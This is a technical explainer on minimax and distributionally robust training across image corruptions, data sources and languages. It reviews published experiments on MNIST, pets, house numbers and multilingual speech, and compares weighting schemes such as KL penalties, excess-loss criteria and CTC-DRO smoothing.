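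These probabilities can also be used as the weights of an ensemble. Averaging the predictions of networks 2 and 4 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of at most 0.42 on every corruption, by the same inequality as before, and takes two forward passes instead of five. But the linear program minimises the loss of a random draw, so an ensemble of all five networks might do better, and the trainer should measure both.

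The method doesn't require T separate training runs. In an experiment on census data with four fairness constraints, Cotter and colleagues saved 100 copies of a linear classifier at regular intervals during a single run. The program kept three of them, and the test error fell from 16.3% to 15.5%. The same approach could work for a single minimax run that alternates between corruptions, if the saved copies include good networks from both sides of the cycle.

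The losses in the program should come from images that were not used in training, because the program can fit chance differences between networks. In another version of the census experiment, the reduced mixture exactly met a 95% target for women on the training data but reached only 94.4% on the test data. The final losses should come from a third set of images.

### Using a single network

Deploying just one of the T networks takes the fewest resources. It is safer to compare all T on held-out images and keep the one with the lowest worst-case loss than to take the last one automatically. The last network is a reasonable candidate if the corruption weights have settled, because it was trained with weights close to the final ones, but it is the worst of the five in the table. The selected network comes with no guarantee, but the trainer can measure its m losses directly.

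The weighted losses recorded during the run give some idea of how much better another single network could be. With an exact oracle, the weighted loss in any round is at most τ, the lowest worst-case loss of any single network. If the highest weighted loss in the run was 0.40, then τ is at least 0.40, and no single network can improve on network 3's worst-case loss of 0.50 by more than 0.10. With an imperfect oracle, the possible improvement may be larger.

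In Chen and colleagues' social-network application, each solution is a group of people who receive a message first. They compared the worst-case reach of the best single group with that of the whole mixture. The best group achieved 99.5% and 85.5% of the mixture's worst-case reach on two sets of graphs based on Wikipedia votes, but 50.9% on a set of random graphs with only 100 people. On another such set, they could check every possible pair of people, and the best pair the algorithm found had 73.3% of the worst-case reach of the best possible pair.

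Another option is to do one more ordinary training run with fixed weights on the corruptions. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) uses this approach for fairness constraints, fixing the weights at the adversary's averages over the previous run. The resulting classifier may be less accurate or slightly violate the constraints. The approach fails when no fixed weights lead to a balanced network, as with P, Q and R.

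The trainer could also distil the ensemble, which means training one new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. The ensemble would label images under every corruption, and the student would then need only one forward pass per image. Apparently no one has published a test of this for a minimax mixture. The closest work is probably *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022), which trains a student to do well on its worst class of images. Its analysis suggests that the teacher need not do well on its own worst class, provided its probabilities are accurate within each class.

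This suggests giving the student a minimax objective too. A student trained to match the ensemble on average over the corruptions may neglect the hardest one, just as an average-trained network can. Even with that objective, a student of the same size and design as the original networks has a worst-case loss of at least τ. The ensemble's may be lower, so a somewhat larger student may be worth the extra computation.

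## What the MNIST comparisons found

Chen and colleagues tested their algorithm on four families of corrupted MNIST digits, and it had the lowest worst-case loss on all four. Part of its advantage came from extra computation. In comparisons where only the corruption weights differed, the improvement over average-case training ranged from about 1% of the loss to a third.

### The experiment

Each family contains undamaged digits and three corruption models:

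- **Background** puts a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- **Shrink** makes the digit 25% smaller horizontally, vertically or in both directions.
- **Pixel** changes each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount. The range is −0.15 to −0.05, −0.05 to 0.05, or 0.05 to 0.15.
- **Mixed** takes one corruption, chosen at random, from each of the other families: the checkerboard, shrinking in both directions, and the negative pixel changes.

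Every method, including the three baselines, trained the network with 1,024 hidden units for 50 rounds of 500 steps, producing 50 networks. The first baseline trained all 50 on a single corruption. The second trained each network on one corruption, rotating through the four. The third was the Hybrid method with each weight fixed at one quarter, which is average-case training.

The table gives the largest of the four expected losses for a network drawn at random from the 50, averaged over ten runs of the whole experiment. The last row is for the ensemble of all 50.

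| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Rotation among specialists | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal mixture | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite ensemble | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, dated July 2017, and its supplement. In the version published at the NIPS conference later that year, Chen and colleagues give the same numbers for the Composite method and its ensemble, but they include no table of baselines and refer readers to the full version for details.

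### Losses that look worse than the networks were

The numbers are cross-entropy losses, not error rates, and guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.30. On three of the four families, even the best specialist had a much higher loss than that on its worst corruption, which can only happen when a network makes confident mistakes.

Rotating among the specialists was worse still. On Background, it had a loss of 28.35 on the worst corruption, so the losses of the four kinds of specialist on that corruption add up to about 113. The best specialist accounts for at most 8.85 of that. A trainer who has only specialists and can't identify the corruption should therefore keep the best one rather than draw among them.

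The minimax methods' losses of 1.25 to 1.48 don't imply a high error rate, though they also look poor for such an easy task. Suppose a network is almost certain of the right digit on 90% of images, but gives the right digit a probability of about four in a million on the other 10%. Its loss is then 1.25. If 50 such networks fail on different images, their average prediction gives the right digit a probability of about 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Something like this probably happened on Pixel, where the loss was 1.25 for a random draw and 0.19 for the ensemble. A difference this large is possible only if the networks gave very different probabilities for the same image.

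The difference between the ensemble's loss of 0.34 on Background and the equal mixture's 2.06 shouldn't be credited to minimax training, because the equal mixture also consists of 50 networks. Averaging their predictions would have lowered its loss too, perhaps by just as much, but Chen and colleagues report no ensemble loss for it.

### How much the corruption weights contributed

Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table separates three changes to the training.

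| Reduction in worst-case loss | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist to equal mixture | 6.79 | 5.45 | 0.52 | 7.29 |
| Equal mixture to Hybrid | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Hybrid to Composite | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Training on all four corruptions with equal weights accounted for over 90% of the improvement from the best specialist to the Hybrid method. Only the middle row isolates the effect of reweighting, because its two methods differ just in their weights. Reweighting cut the equal mixture's loss by 33% on Background, 15% on Shrink, 7% on Mixed and about 1% on Pixel. On Pixel, the 95% confidence intervals touch at 1.30 (1.30 to 1.31 for the equal mixture and 1.28 to 1.30 for Hybrid), so reweighting may have had no effect there.

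The last row reflects the Composite method's extra computation and less noisy gradient. Chen and colleagues didn't run an equal-weight version of Composite, which would have shown how much these help by themselves. On Mixed and Pixel, switching from Hybrid to Composite lowered the loss more than reweighting did. With the same amount of computation, fixed equal weights might therefore have achieved much of Composite's advantage on those two.

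Pixel's small gain is unsurprising, because its corruptions are mild and similar and the best specialist already came within 0.52 of the equal mixture. But a failing specialist doesn't predict a large gain from minimax training. The best specialists did about equally badly on Background and Mixed, yet reweighting helped nearly seven times as much on Background.

The checkerboard alone can't explain that difference. It makes up a quarter of the training images in both families, and the equal mixture's loss on it was at most 1.46 on Mixed. So on Background, the worst corruption was the tint or the gradient, or else training on those two made the checkerboard harder to learn. The published table has only the largest loss for each family, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

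The same paper's social-network experiments add a control for the possibility that a mixture does well simply because its solutions vary. Chen and colleagues also perturbed the equal weights at random, by about as much as the minimax algorithm had moved them. In one test, the task was to pick two people out of 100 to receive a message, with 50 possible patterns of influence. The group chosen with equal weights reached 3.1 people in the worst case, the randomly perturbed mixture 22.0 and the minimax mixture 36.3, so more than half the gain came from variety alone. In a test on a larger graph of Wikipedia votes, the figures were 82.3, 83.4 and 94.3, so variety explained less than a tenth of the gain. For the digits, the equal-mixture baseline is already a random draw from 50 networks, which controls for part of this effect.

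### Weights that settle

The table probably understates what reweighting can do. Its results were obtained with the theorem's small step size, so more of the 50 networks were trained while the corruption weights were still close to equal. Chen and colleagues also tried a larger step, which gave lower losses. Adding rounds also reduces the share of these early networks, but with diminishing returns.

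Chen and colleagues don't report an ordinary training run with the corruption weights fixed at their settled values. That run would have shown whether the other 49 networks are needed for anything besides an ensemble.

### A repeat with longer training

Each of those networks saw less than one full pass through the training images. Cotter and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2018 on four corrupted data sets from the original experiment, but they don't say which family these came from. They used the same size of network but trained it for 50,000 steps in a single run. For the average-trained baseline, that is about 23 passes through the four corrupted copies of the training set. They saved a copy of the network every 500 steps, 100 in all, and used validation images to choose the learning rate.

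The table gives error rates in per cent on the test images.

| Method | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, random draw from 100 copies | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.01 | 2.52 |
| Average, last copy | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 1.75 |
| Minimax, random draw from 100 copies | 2.04 | 2.15 | 1.96 | 2.04 |
| Minimax, after the linear program | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.62 |

The linear program could have spread the probability over several networks, but it put all of it on one. The second and fourth rows therefore compare two single networks, and the minimax network's worst error rate is 0.25 points lower. Its four error rates also vary less, with a range of 0.05 points instead of 0.17.

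After longer training, the corruption weights had much less error left to reduce. The average-trained network's final training error was 0.40% on set 2 and below 0.1% on the others, while the minimax network's was at most 0.01% on every set. This is close to the situation Słowik and Bottou describe, in which a network fits every corruption and the weights hardly matter.

The comparison of single networks isn't quite fair. Cotter and colleagues used a linear program to pick the best of 100 copies on the training data for minimax training, but took the last copy for the baseline. They could have run the same linear program on the baseline's copies, and it might have found a better one.

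The other three columns give some reason to suspect that selection helped. A method that only shifts emphasis towards the worst corruption should usually do slightly worse on the others, but here the error rate fell on all four sets, by 0.11 to 0.14 points on the three easier ones. So about half of the 0.25-point gain on set 2, the worst set, is part of a general improvement, and the rest is specific to that set.

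The two random draws compare the methods on equal terms, and the worst error rate falls from 2.66% to 2.15%. But a random draw includes copies from the first few thousand training steps, which few trainers would deploy, so this comparison partly favors the method that learns faster.

### How firm a quarter of a point is

MNIST has 10,000 test images. If a network's true error rate is p, the rate measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 10,000, this is 0.14 percentage points for p = 1.92% and 0.13 for p = 1.67%.

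If the two measurements were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.19 points. The gap of 0.25 points is 1.3 times that, and a 95% interval for the true difference would run from −0.12 to 0.62. A gap of this size would equal two standard errors if the test set had about 23,000 images.

The measurements aren't independent, however, because both networks read the same digits, and some digits are hard for any network. On set 2 the average-trained network misread 192 images and the minimax network 167. Images that both misread tell us nothing about which is better, so the evidence lies in those that only one of them misread. If there are d of these, the difference of 25 images has a standard error of roughly √d. The number they both misread determines d:

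| Images both networks misread | Images only one misread (d) | Standard error, in images | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 239 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 159 | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| 130 | 99 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

The gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors if the networks share at least 99 mistakes. Two networks of the same design trained on the same digits could plausibly share that many, but the published error rates don't show how many they share. The lower rates on the other three sets add little independent support, because those sets are altered copies of the same 10,000 images.

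The 0.51-point gap between the random draws is better supported. It would be about 2.4 standard errors even if the two measurements were independent.

These calculations don't account for the randomness of training. A different starting point or image order could change either error rate, and Cotter and colleagues give only one figure for each method and set, with no interval. Chen and colleagues did repeat their runs, but they measured loss, so their narrow intervals don't apply to error rates. The repeat makes it likely that minimax training helps slightly on these digits even after long training, but it doesn't establish by how much.

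### Pets and house numbers

*Robust Optimization over Multiple Domains* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) reports a later comparison that used photographs and larger networks. The goal was to train one model that works well on data from several sources. The method updates the network and the weights on the sources in a single run, with a penalty that keeps those weights close to equal. Every batch contains the same number of images from each source, both for this method and for the equal mixture, so the comparison isolates the effect of the weights. The Composite method was tested without this kind of control.

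In the first experiment, ResNet18, an 18-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, learned to recognise 24 kinds of pet. Half the task used ImageNet pictures and half used VGG, a cleaner collection. Qian and colleagues also ran the algorithm of Chen and colleagues for 50 rounds of 100 steps each. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet | VGG | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
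| ImageNet specialist | 89.92 | 80.44 | 80.44 |
| VGG specialist | 77.92 | 86.85 | 77.92 |
| Equal mixture | 88.50 | 89.85 | 88.50 |
| Chen and colleagues' algorithm | 88.92 | 89.99 | 88.92 |
| Qian and colleagues' method | 89.42 | 89.35 | 89.35 |

The ranking agrees with the digit experiments, but the differences are tiny. The ImageNet accuracies all match whole numbers of pictures out of 1,200, which would mean 50 test pictures for each kind of pet. If so, the equal mixture got 1,062 right, Chen and colleagues' algorithm 1,067 and the new method 1,073. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so this test is not precise enough to rank the three. There was also little room for improvement, since the ImageNet specialist was only 1.4 points better than the equal mixture on ImageNet pictures. The worst training losses differed more clearly, at 0.17, 0.15 and 0.12.

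Qian and colleagues also built two true corruption families from the ImageNet pets by adding Gaussian noise at four strengths, one of them zero. Their method lowered the highest training loss among the four strengths and left the lowest almost unchanged. In the milder family, all four strengths ended with similar losses. They report only training losses for these families, so we don't know whether the improvement carried over to new pictures.

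Chen and colleagues' algorithm took nearly three times as long to run 5,000 training steps as the new method did, because it measured the losses on the whole data set after every round instead of on a small sample. The new method took about as long as the equal mixture.

The second experiment combined MNIST with SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, and trained AlexNet, an older image network. The SVHN test set has 26,032 images, which is large enough to distinguish the two methods. Accuracy on it rose from 91.33% with the equal mixture to 92.14% with adaptive weights, a gap of more than three standard errors. This was also higher than the 91.84% of the network trained on house numbers alone. But the error rate on handwritten digits, the easier source, rose by about half, from 1.26% to 1.87%.

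## When one corruption takes all the weight

When Qian and colleagues trained a network on house numbers and handwritten digits, adaptive weights improved accuracy on house numbers but raised the error rate on digits by half. House numbers are harder to read, and even a network trained only on them misread 8.2%, so they would stay the worst source unless the network became very bad at digits. If nothing limits the weights, minimax training keeps adding weight to such a source even when there is little left to gain.

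One corruption can take all the weight for two reasons. It may have a high loss under even the best network, so that its loss is not comparable with the others, and the trainer should then correct the losses. Or the weights may respond too strongly to small or random differences between the losses, and the trainer should then limit the weights.

### Losses with different floors

The noise floor of a corruption is the lowest loss that any available network can reach on it. Heavy blur may make some digits impossible to tell apart, for example, and no amount of training removes that part of the loss. The excess loss is the loss minus the noise floor. Suppose blur has a floor of 0.6 and tilt a floor of 0.1, and the trainer is choosing between two networks:

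| Network | Loss on blur | Loss on tilt | Largest loss | Excess on blur | Excess on tilt | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The minimax rule picks A, which gains 0.03 on blur and gives up 0.40 on tilt. Minimising the largest excess loss picks B.

The multiplicative weights rule fails in the same way. Suppose the training oracle returns whichever of the two networks has the lower weighted loss. It returns B until the weight on blur passes 0.93, which takes 16 rounds with a step size of 0.333, the value that minimises the regret bound for two corruptions and 50 rounds. From then on it returns A, but the weight on blur still rises, to about 0.97 after 50 rounds, because A also has a higher loss on blur than on the other corruption. If the trainer subtracts each corruption's floor from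 its loss before adding it to the running total, B's excess loss is 0.05 on both corruptions, so the weights stay at 0.5 and the oracle returns B every round.

Subtracting the floors also helps when a corruption erases the digit. The floor for that corruption is ln 10, so a good digit reader has an excess loss near zero on the erased images. The network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth has an excess loss of about 2.30 on clean images, so it no longer ties for best.

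Minimising the largest excess loss is Savage's 1951 rule applied to trained models. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which it differs from the plain worst-case rule. The task is to guess a number, with squared error as the loss. In the first distribution the number is always 0.1. In the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so no guess has an expected loss below 0.25. Only two guesses are allowed. Guessing 0.3 gives expected losses of 0.04 on the first distribution and 0.29 on the second, while guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. The plain rule selects 0.6, because its larger loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. The excess-loss rule selects 0.3, because it is only 0.03 worse than 0.6 on the second distribution, while 0.6 is 0.21 worse than 0.3 on the first.

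Excess loss isn't always the better criterion. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, the first model has losses of 0 and 1 on two distributions, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has just over 0.5 (say 0.51) and 0.4. The lowest losses on the two distributions are 0 and 0.4, so the models' largest excess losses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51. The excess criterion picks the second model, although the third is 0.5 better on one distribution and only 0.01 worse on the other. The plain worst-case rule picks the third. The excess criterion chooses badly here because it compares the second and third models with the first model's loss of 0, which neither comes near. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting can cause this in practice, which is a good reason to measure specialists on images they weren't trained on.

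### What it takes to estimate the floors

Nobody knows the true floors, but rough estimates can be good enough. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict the next word on a mixture of 10% restaurant reviews and 90% newswire. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. On new reviews, perplexity was 32 for a model trained only on reviews and 43 for one trained on the mixture in the ordinary way.

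They then sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and trained for the worst mixtures of topics. They subtracted a bigram model's loss from the loss on each topic; a bigram model predicts each word from the one before it. This lowered the perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase that the newswire had caused. Without the subtraction, training concentrated almost entirely on newswire, whose sentences are less predictable, and the model did worse on reviews when they were a small share of the mixture.

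A bigram model predicts text much worse than the networks Oren and colleagues were training, so its losses are far above the true floors. They point out that this does no harm if the overestimate is about the same for every topic, because raising all the floors by the same amount lowers all the excess losses equally and leaves their order unchanged. In the example with blur and tilt, the criterion picks A only if the estimated difference between the two floors is wrong by more than 0.40.

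For a corruption family, the specialists' losses in the cross-test table are natural estimates of the floors. A trainer who has already made that table can reuse those losses. Otherwise, estimating the floors requires m additional training runs.

For convex losses, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, show that this extra work needn't change how the total cost grows. Their simplest procedure has three stages:

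1. Train a specialist on each of the m distributions for T steps.
2. Measure each specialist's loss on T new samples.
3. Run minimax training on the excess losses for T steps, with one sample from every distribution at each step.

This takes 3mT samples, and the final error shrinks in proportion to √(ln m / T), as it would if the floors were known. The second stage is optional. The trainer has to fix T in advance and gets no usable network before the last stage, so Zhang and colleagues also give a version that trains the specialists and the shared model side by side. At each step, it compares the shared model with the current specialist on the same sample and uses the difference to update the weights. The specialists are poor at first, which biases these differences, but the bias shrinks fast enough to keep the same rate up to logarithmic factors. This version needs a lot of memory when the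 networks are large, because 75 corruptions would require storing 76 networks at once.

Agarwal and Zhang's earlier algorithm is the T-round method with excess losses in the weight update. They propose n² rounds for n training examples, to make the optimisation error as small as their best statistical bound. With 55,000 digits, that would be about three billion training runs, so the number is only of theoretical interest.

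Apart from measurement noise, a specialist's loss can only overestimate the floor. If each estimate is at most δ too high, the network that minimises the largest estimated excess has a true largest excess within δ of the best possible. The error does the most harm on the corruption with the least well-trained specialist, because its excess loss is underestimated and it gets too little weight. Giving every specialist the same number of training steps doesn't rule this out, since harder corruptions may take longer to learn.

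Subtracting floors also makes the minimax guarantee more sensitive to an imperfect oracle. The floors don't depend on the network, so a network that minimises the weighted loss also minimises the weighted excess loss. But with equal weights, network B has a weighted loss of 0.40, so an oracle with α = 1.1 can be off by 0.04, nearly as much as B's excess loss of 0.05. The version of the guarantee with an additive error is more useful here.

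### Speech recognition in six languages at a time

In speech recognition, losses can differ between languages for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. The model divides a recording into short frames and, for each frame, gives a probability to every character and to a blank. Many sequences of these symbols spell the same text once repeated symbols are merged and blanks removed. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all sequences that spell the correct text.

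The probability of each sequence is a product with one factor per frame. Suppose one sequence accounts for nearly all the probability and each of its symbols has a probability of 0.95. The loss is then 5.1 for a recording of 100 frames and 25.6 for one of 500, although the probability per frame is the same. Longer recordings also allow more sequences that spell the right text, but usually not enough to offset the increase in loss. Group DRO (which trains a single model and raises a group's weight with its loss) therefore gave a large weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though it was among the languages the models recognised best.

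Dividing each recording's loss by its length is simple, but it also shrinks the gradients from long recordings, which contain the most information. On one set of languages, group DRO had a character error rate of 86.6% on its worst language. Dividing the losses by the number of frames raised this to 91.5%, and dividing by the number of characters raised it to 170.7%. (The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra characters in the output as errors.) Bartelds and colleagues also decided against subtracting floors, because they knew of no simple speech model that could reliably estimate the floors, and training specialists would take too much computation.

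The method, CTC-DRO, makes two changes to group DRO. The first is to match the amount of audio across batches, so that each contains about 50 seconds of speech from one language. The weight update then uses the sum of the losses in the batch instead of their mean. These totals are easier to compare, even though one batch may hold four long recordings and another twenty short ones. The weights change only after every language has contributed at least one batch.

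The second change is a smoothed weight update:

w_i ← w_i × exp( η L_i / (w_i + κ) ), rescaled so that the weights add up to one

Here η is the step size and κ is a smoothing constant. Dividing by w_i + κ slows the growth of weights that are already large. If two languages have the same loss but weights of 0.5 and 0.1, then with κ = 0.1 the exponent for the second is three times that for the first. When κ is very large, the division affects all languages almost equally, and the rule becomes the ordinary one with a smaller step.

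For fixed losses, the ordinary rule eventually puts all the weight on the largest. The smoothed rule settles where w_i + κ is proportional to L_i for every loss with a positive weight. With losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.06, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.60. With κ = 1, the largest loss still gets all the weight, so smoothing prevents concentration only when κ is small enough.

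The smoothed rule can also choose the better network in the blur and tilt example without estimating the floors. With κ = 0.1, the weight on blur settles at 0.875 while the oracle returns B, below the 0.93 at which the oracle would switch to A. With κ = 0.5, the weight passes 0.93 and the oracle switches. Smoothing therefore limits the damage from unequal floors, but a weight of 0.875 on blur is still seven times the weight on tilt when both have the same excess loss.

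Bartelds and colleagues tested the method on two large pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R. They built five sets of six languages from a public benchmark. For each set, they drew two languages at random from the 10% with the highest error rates in earlier work, two from the 10% with the lowest, and two from the rest. Each language had an hour of speech for training and ten minutes for testing. The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning with the same length-matched batches as the new method, while group DRO kept its original batches. The table gives character error rates in per cent, first for the worst language in each set and then for the average over its six languages.

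| Model and set | Worst: baseline | Worst: group DRO | Worst: CTC-DRO | Average: baseline | Average: group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMS, 1 | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 30.5 | 22.9 |
| MMS, 2 | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 15.0 |
| MMS, 3 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 15.3 |
| MMS, 4 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| MMS, 5 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 24.3 |
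| XLS-R, 1 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |
| XLS-R, 2 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 19.0 | 21.6 | 15.8 |
| XLS-R, 3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| XLS-R, 4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 13.7 |
| XLS-R, 5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 23.8 |
| Mean of the ten | 57.0 | 55.4 | 43.9 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 18.4 |

On average, group DRO hardly improved the error on the worst language. It raised the worst error in four of the ten rows and the average error in all ten. CTC-DRO lowered the worst error in all ten rows and the average error in nine. With more training data for the first two sets, the largest improvement was on set 2 with XLS-R, where CTC-DRO lowered the worst error from 97.2% to 51.4%, while group DRO raised it to 102.9%.

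Some of the smaller improvements are not consistent when the experiment is repeated. Bartelds and colleagues trained the baseline and CTC-DRO with four random seeds on sets 1 and 3. On set 3, CTC-DRO had the lower worst error with only two of the four seeds for each model, and for XLS-R its mean was 1.5 points higher than the baseline's. On set 1, it had the lower worst error with three seeds for MMS and all four for XLS-R, and the mean reductions were 2.1 and 17.9 points. The comparison also slightly favours CTC-DRO, because they chose the best of six combinations of its step size and κ on development data. They chose between two settings for group DRO and tuned only the learning rate for the baseline.

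To see which change mattered more, they removed each in turn on set 5. Without length matching, the worst error for MMS rose from 57.5% to 84.6%. Without smoothing, it rose to 102.1% and the average error rose from 24.3% to 97.9%, so the model had practically stopped working. The step size may explain part of that collapse, because the summed losses in a batch are much larger than the means that group DRO uses. With 18 languages, the complete method still lowered the worst error for both models by about 9% in relative terms, although the average error for MMS rose from 19.9% to 20.5%.

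### A penalty on uneven weights

The weights can also become too concentrated when the losses are comparable, because the maximum depends on only one corruption. If one corruption has a loss of 0.51 and another has a loss of 0.50, the first gets all the weight. The network may then get worse on the second until its loss is the larger one and all the weight moves to it.

The penalty on uneven weights that Feoktistov and colleagues used against cycling also helps here. With strength λ, it changes the objective to

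min over θ of max over w of [ Σ_i w_i L_i(θ) − λ Σ_i w_i ln(m w_i) ]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the corruption weights and equal weights. It is zero when the weights are equal and ln m when one corruption has all the weight.

This objective leads to the formula given earlier for the weights at fixed losses. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one corruption to another can't help, so L_i − λ ln(m w_i) must be the same for all i. It follows that

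w_i is proportional to exp(L_i / λ)

Putting these weights back into the objective gives

λ ln( (exp(L_1/λ) + … + exp(L_m/λ)) / m )

This expression approaches the largest loss as λ approaches zero, and the mean loss as λ grows. For large λ, it is roughly the mean plus 1/(2λ) times the variance of the losses. The trainer can minimise the expression directly when all m losses are available at each step, or update the weights separately when they aren't.

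λ is easier to choose because the formula gives it the same units as the loss. A corruption whose loss is higher than another's by λ gets about 2.7 times the weight. If a difference of 0.1 should double the weight, λ must be 0.1 / ln 2, or about 0.144. The weights depend only on the differences between losses, so adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change them. Doubling every loss has the same effect on the weights as halving λ.

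A speech pretraining study allows a check on real losses. In *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on about 8,100 hours of unlabelled speech in five languages. The training program hides parts of a recording, and the network predicts which entry in a fixed random list, called a codebook, is closest to each hidden frame. They used four codebooks and treated each as a group. The groups are therefore four prediction targets for the same audio, not four corruptions, but the weights work the same way.

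At one training step with the penalty, the losses on the four codebooks were 3.4055, 3.4789, 3.4152 and 3.5800. With λ = 1, the formula gives these weights:

| Codebook | Loss | exp(loss − 3.4055) | Weight from the formula | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4055 | 1.000 | 0.2338 | 0.2338 |
| 2 | 3.4789 | 1.076 | 0.2516 | 0.2517 |
| 3 | 3.4152 | 1.010 | 0.2361 | 0.2361 |
| 4 | 3.5800 | 1.191 | 0.2784 | 0.2784 |

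Khan and colleagues don't state the value of λ for this example, but given the match, it was almost certainly 1. The match also means the weights had settled, since the program changes them only a little at each step. In a separate run without the penalty, the fourth codebook had all the weight, although its loss of 3.3513 was only 0.04 above the next highest.

After pretraining, they fine-tuned the network on transcribed speech in each language and measured the share of words it got wrong. The mean word error rate over the five languages was 8.9% with equal weights and 9.1% for the pure worst case (λ = 0). With the penalty it was 8.6% for λ = 0.5, 8.4% for λ = 1 and 8.6% for λ = 1.5. Half of the improvement from equal weights to λ = 1 came from Portuguese, which had the least data and whose error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.7%.

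All three penalised runs beat both extremes, which is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. At λ = 1 the weights in the example were between 0.23 and 0.28, so training was close to plain averaging, and it is surprising that such a small change would remove half a percentage point of errors. Khan and colleagues report one result for each setting, so we can't tell how much a second run would differ. The minimax objective is about the final loss on the worst codebook, but they measured performance on a later task instead.

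The penalty can also partly make up for unequal floors. In the example with blur and tilt, network B is best under the penalised objective for any λ above about 0.084. But the penalty does this by moving the objective towards the average, which also puts less weight on a corruption that really is lagging behind.

### Other objectives between the average and the maximum

Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the worst cases, which make up a chosen share of the total. With four equally common corruptions, a share of one half gives the mean of the two largest losses, a share of one quarter gives the maximum, and a share of one gives the ordinary mean. Oren and colleagues used this objective for their topics. It caps the weights, so with a share of one half, no corruption can have more than twice its normal weight. The trainer chooses only the share, which is easier to explain than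 λ. But the weights still jump when two corruptions near the cut-off swap ranks by loss.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, compare several other objectives for small changes to individual images. The same formulas work for a list of corruptions. One, which they credit to Rice and colleagues (2021), raises each loss to a power q, takes the mean, and then takes the q-th root. With q = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. Robey and colleagues note that this norm is hard to compute during training when an image can change in infinitely many ways. A short list of corruptions avoids that problem. They also discuss the logarithmic formula that results from the KL penalty, and warn that its gradients become unstable when λ is small and the formula is close to the maximum.

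They propose ignoring a small share ρ of the possible changes and minimising the largest loss on the rest. On CIFAR-10, when they required networks to withstand 99% of the allowed changes to an image, their method beat all the baselines by six percentage points. With ten equally weighted corruptions and ρ = 0.1, this objective is the second-largest loss. That is a very simple way to deal with a single hopeless corruption, but it gives no protection on the corruption it ignores. Ignoring a few rare pixel patterns out of billions may be acceptable, but ignoring one of ten scanners is much less so.

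The table compares these objectives for losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The weights are each corruption's share in the next gradient step.

| Objective | Value | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.49 | 0.19, 0.21, 0.23, 0.38 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 0.52 | 0.11, 0.17, 0.22, 0.50 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.13, 0.16, 0.19, 0.52 |
| Mean of the worst half | 0.65 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
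| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Maximum after ignoring the worst quarter | 0.40 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

Three of the rows give the hardest corruption about half the weight but divide the rest very differently. The mean of the worst half gives the two easiest corruptions no weight, so the network may forget them until their losses rise enough to put them back in the worst half. The KL penalty and the power mean always keep some weight on every corruption with a positive loss, which makes them safer for a single training run. The power mean with q = 2 weights corruptions in proportion to their losses, and the smoothed update of CTC-DRO settles at the same weights when κ is close to zero.

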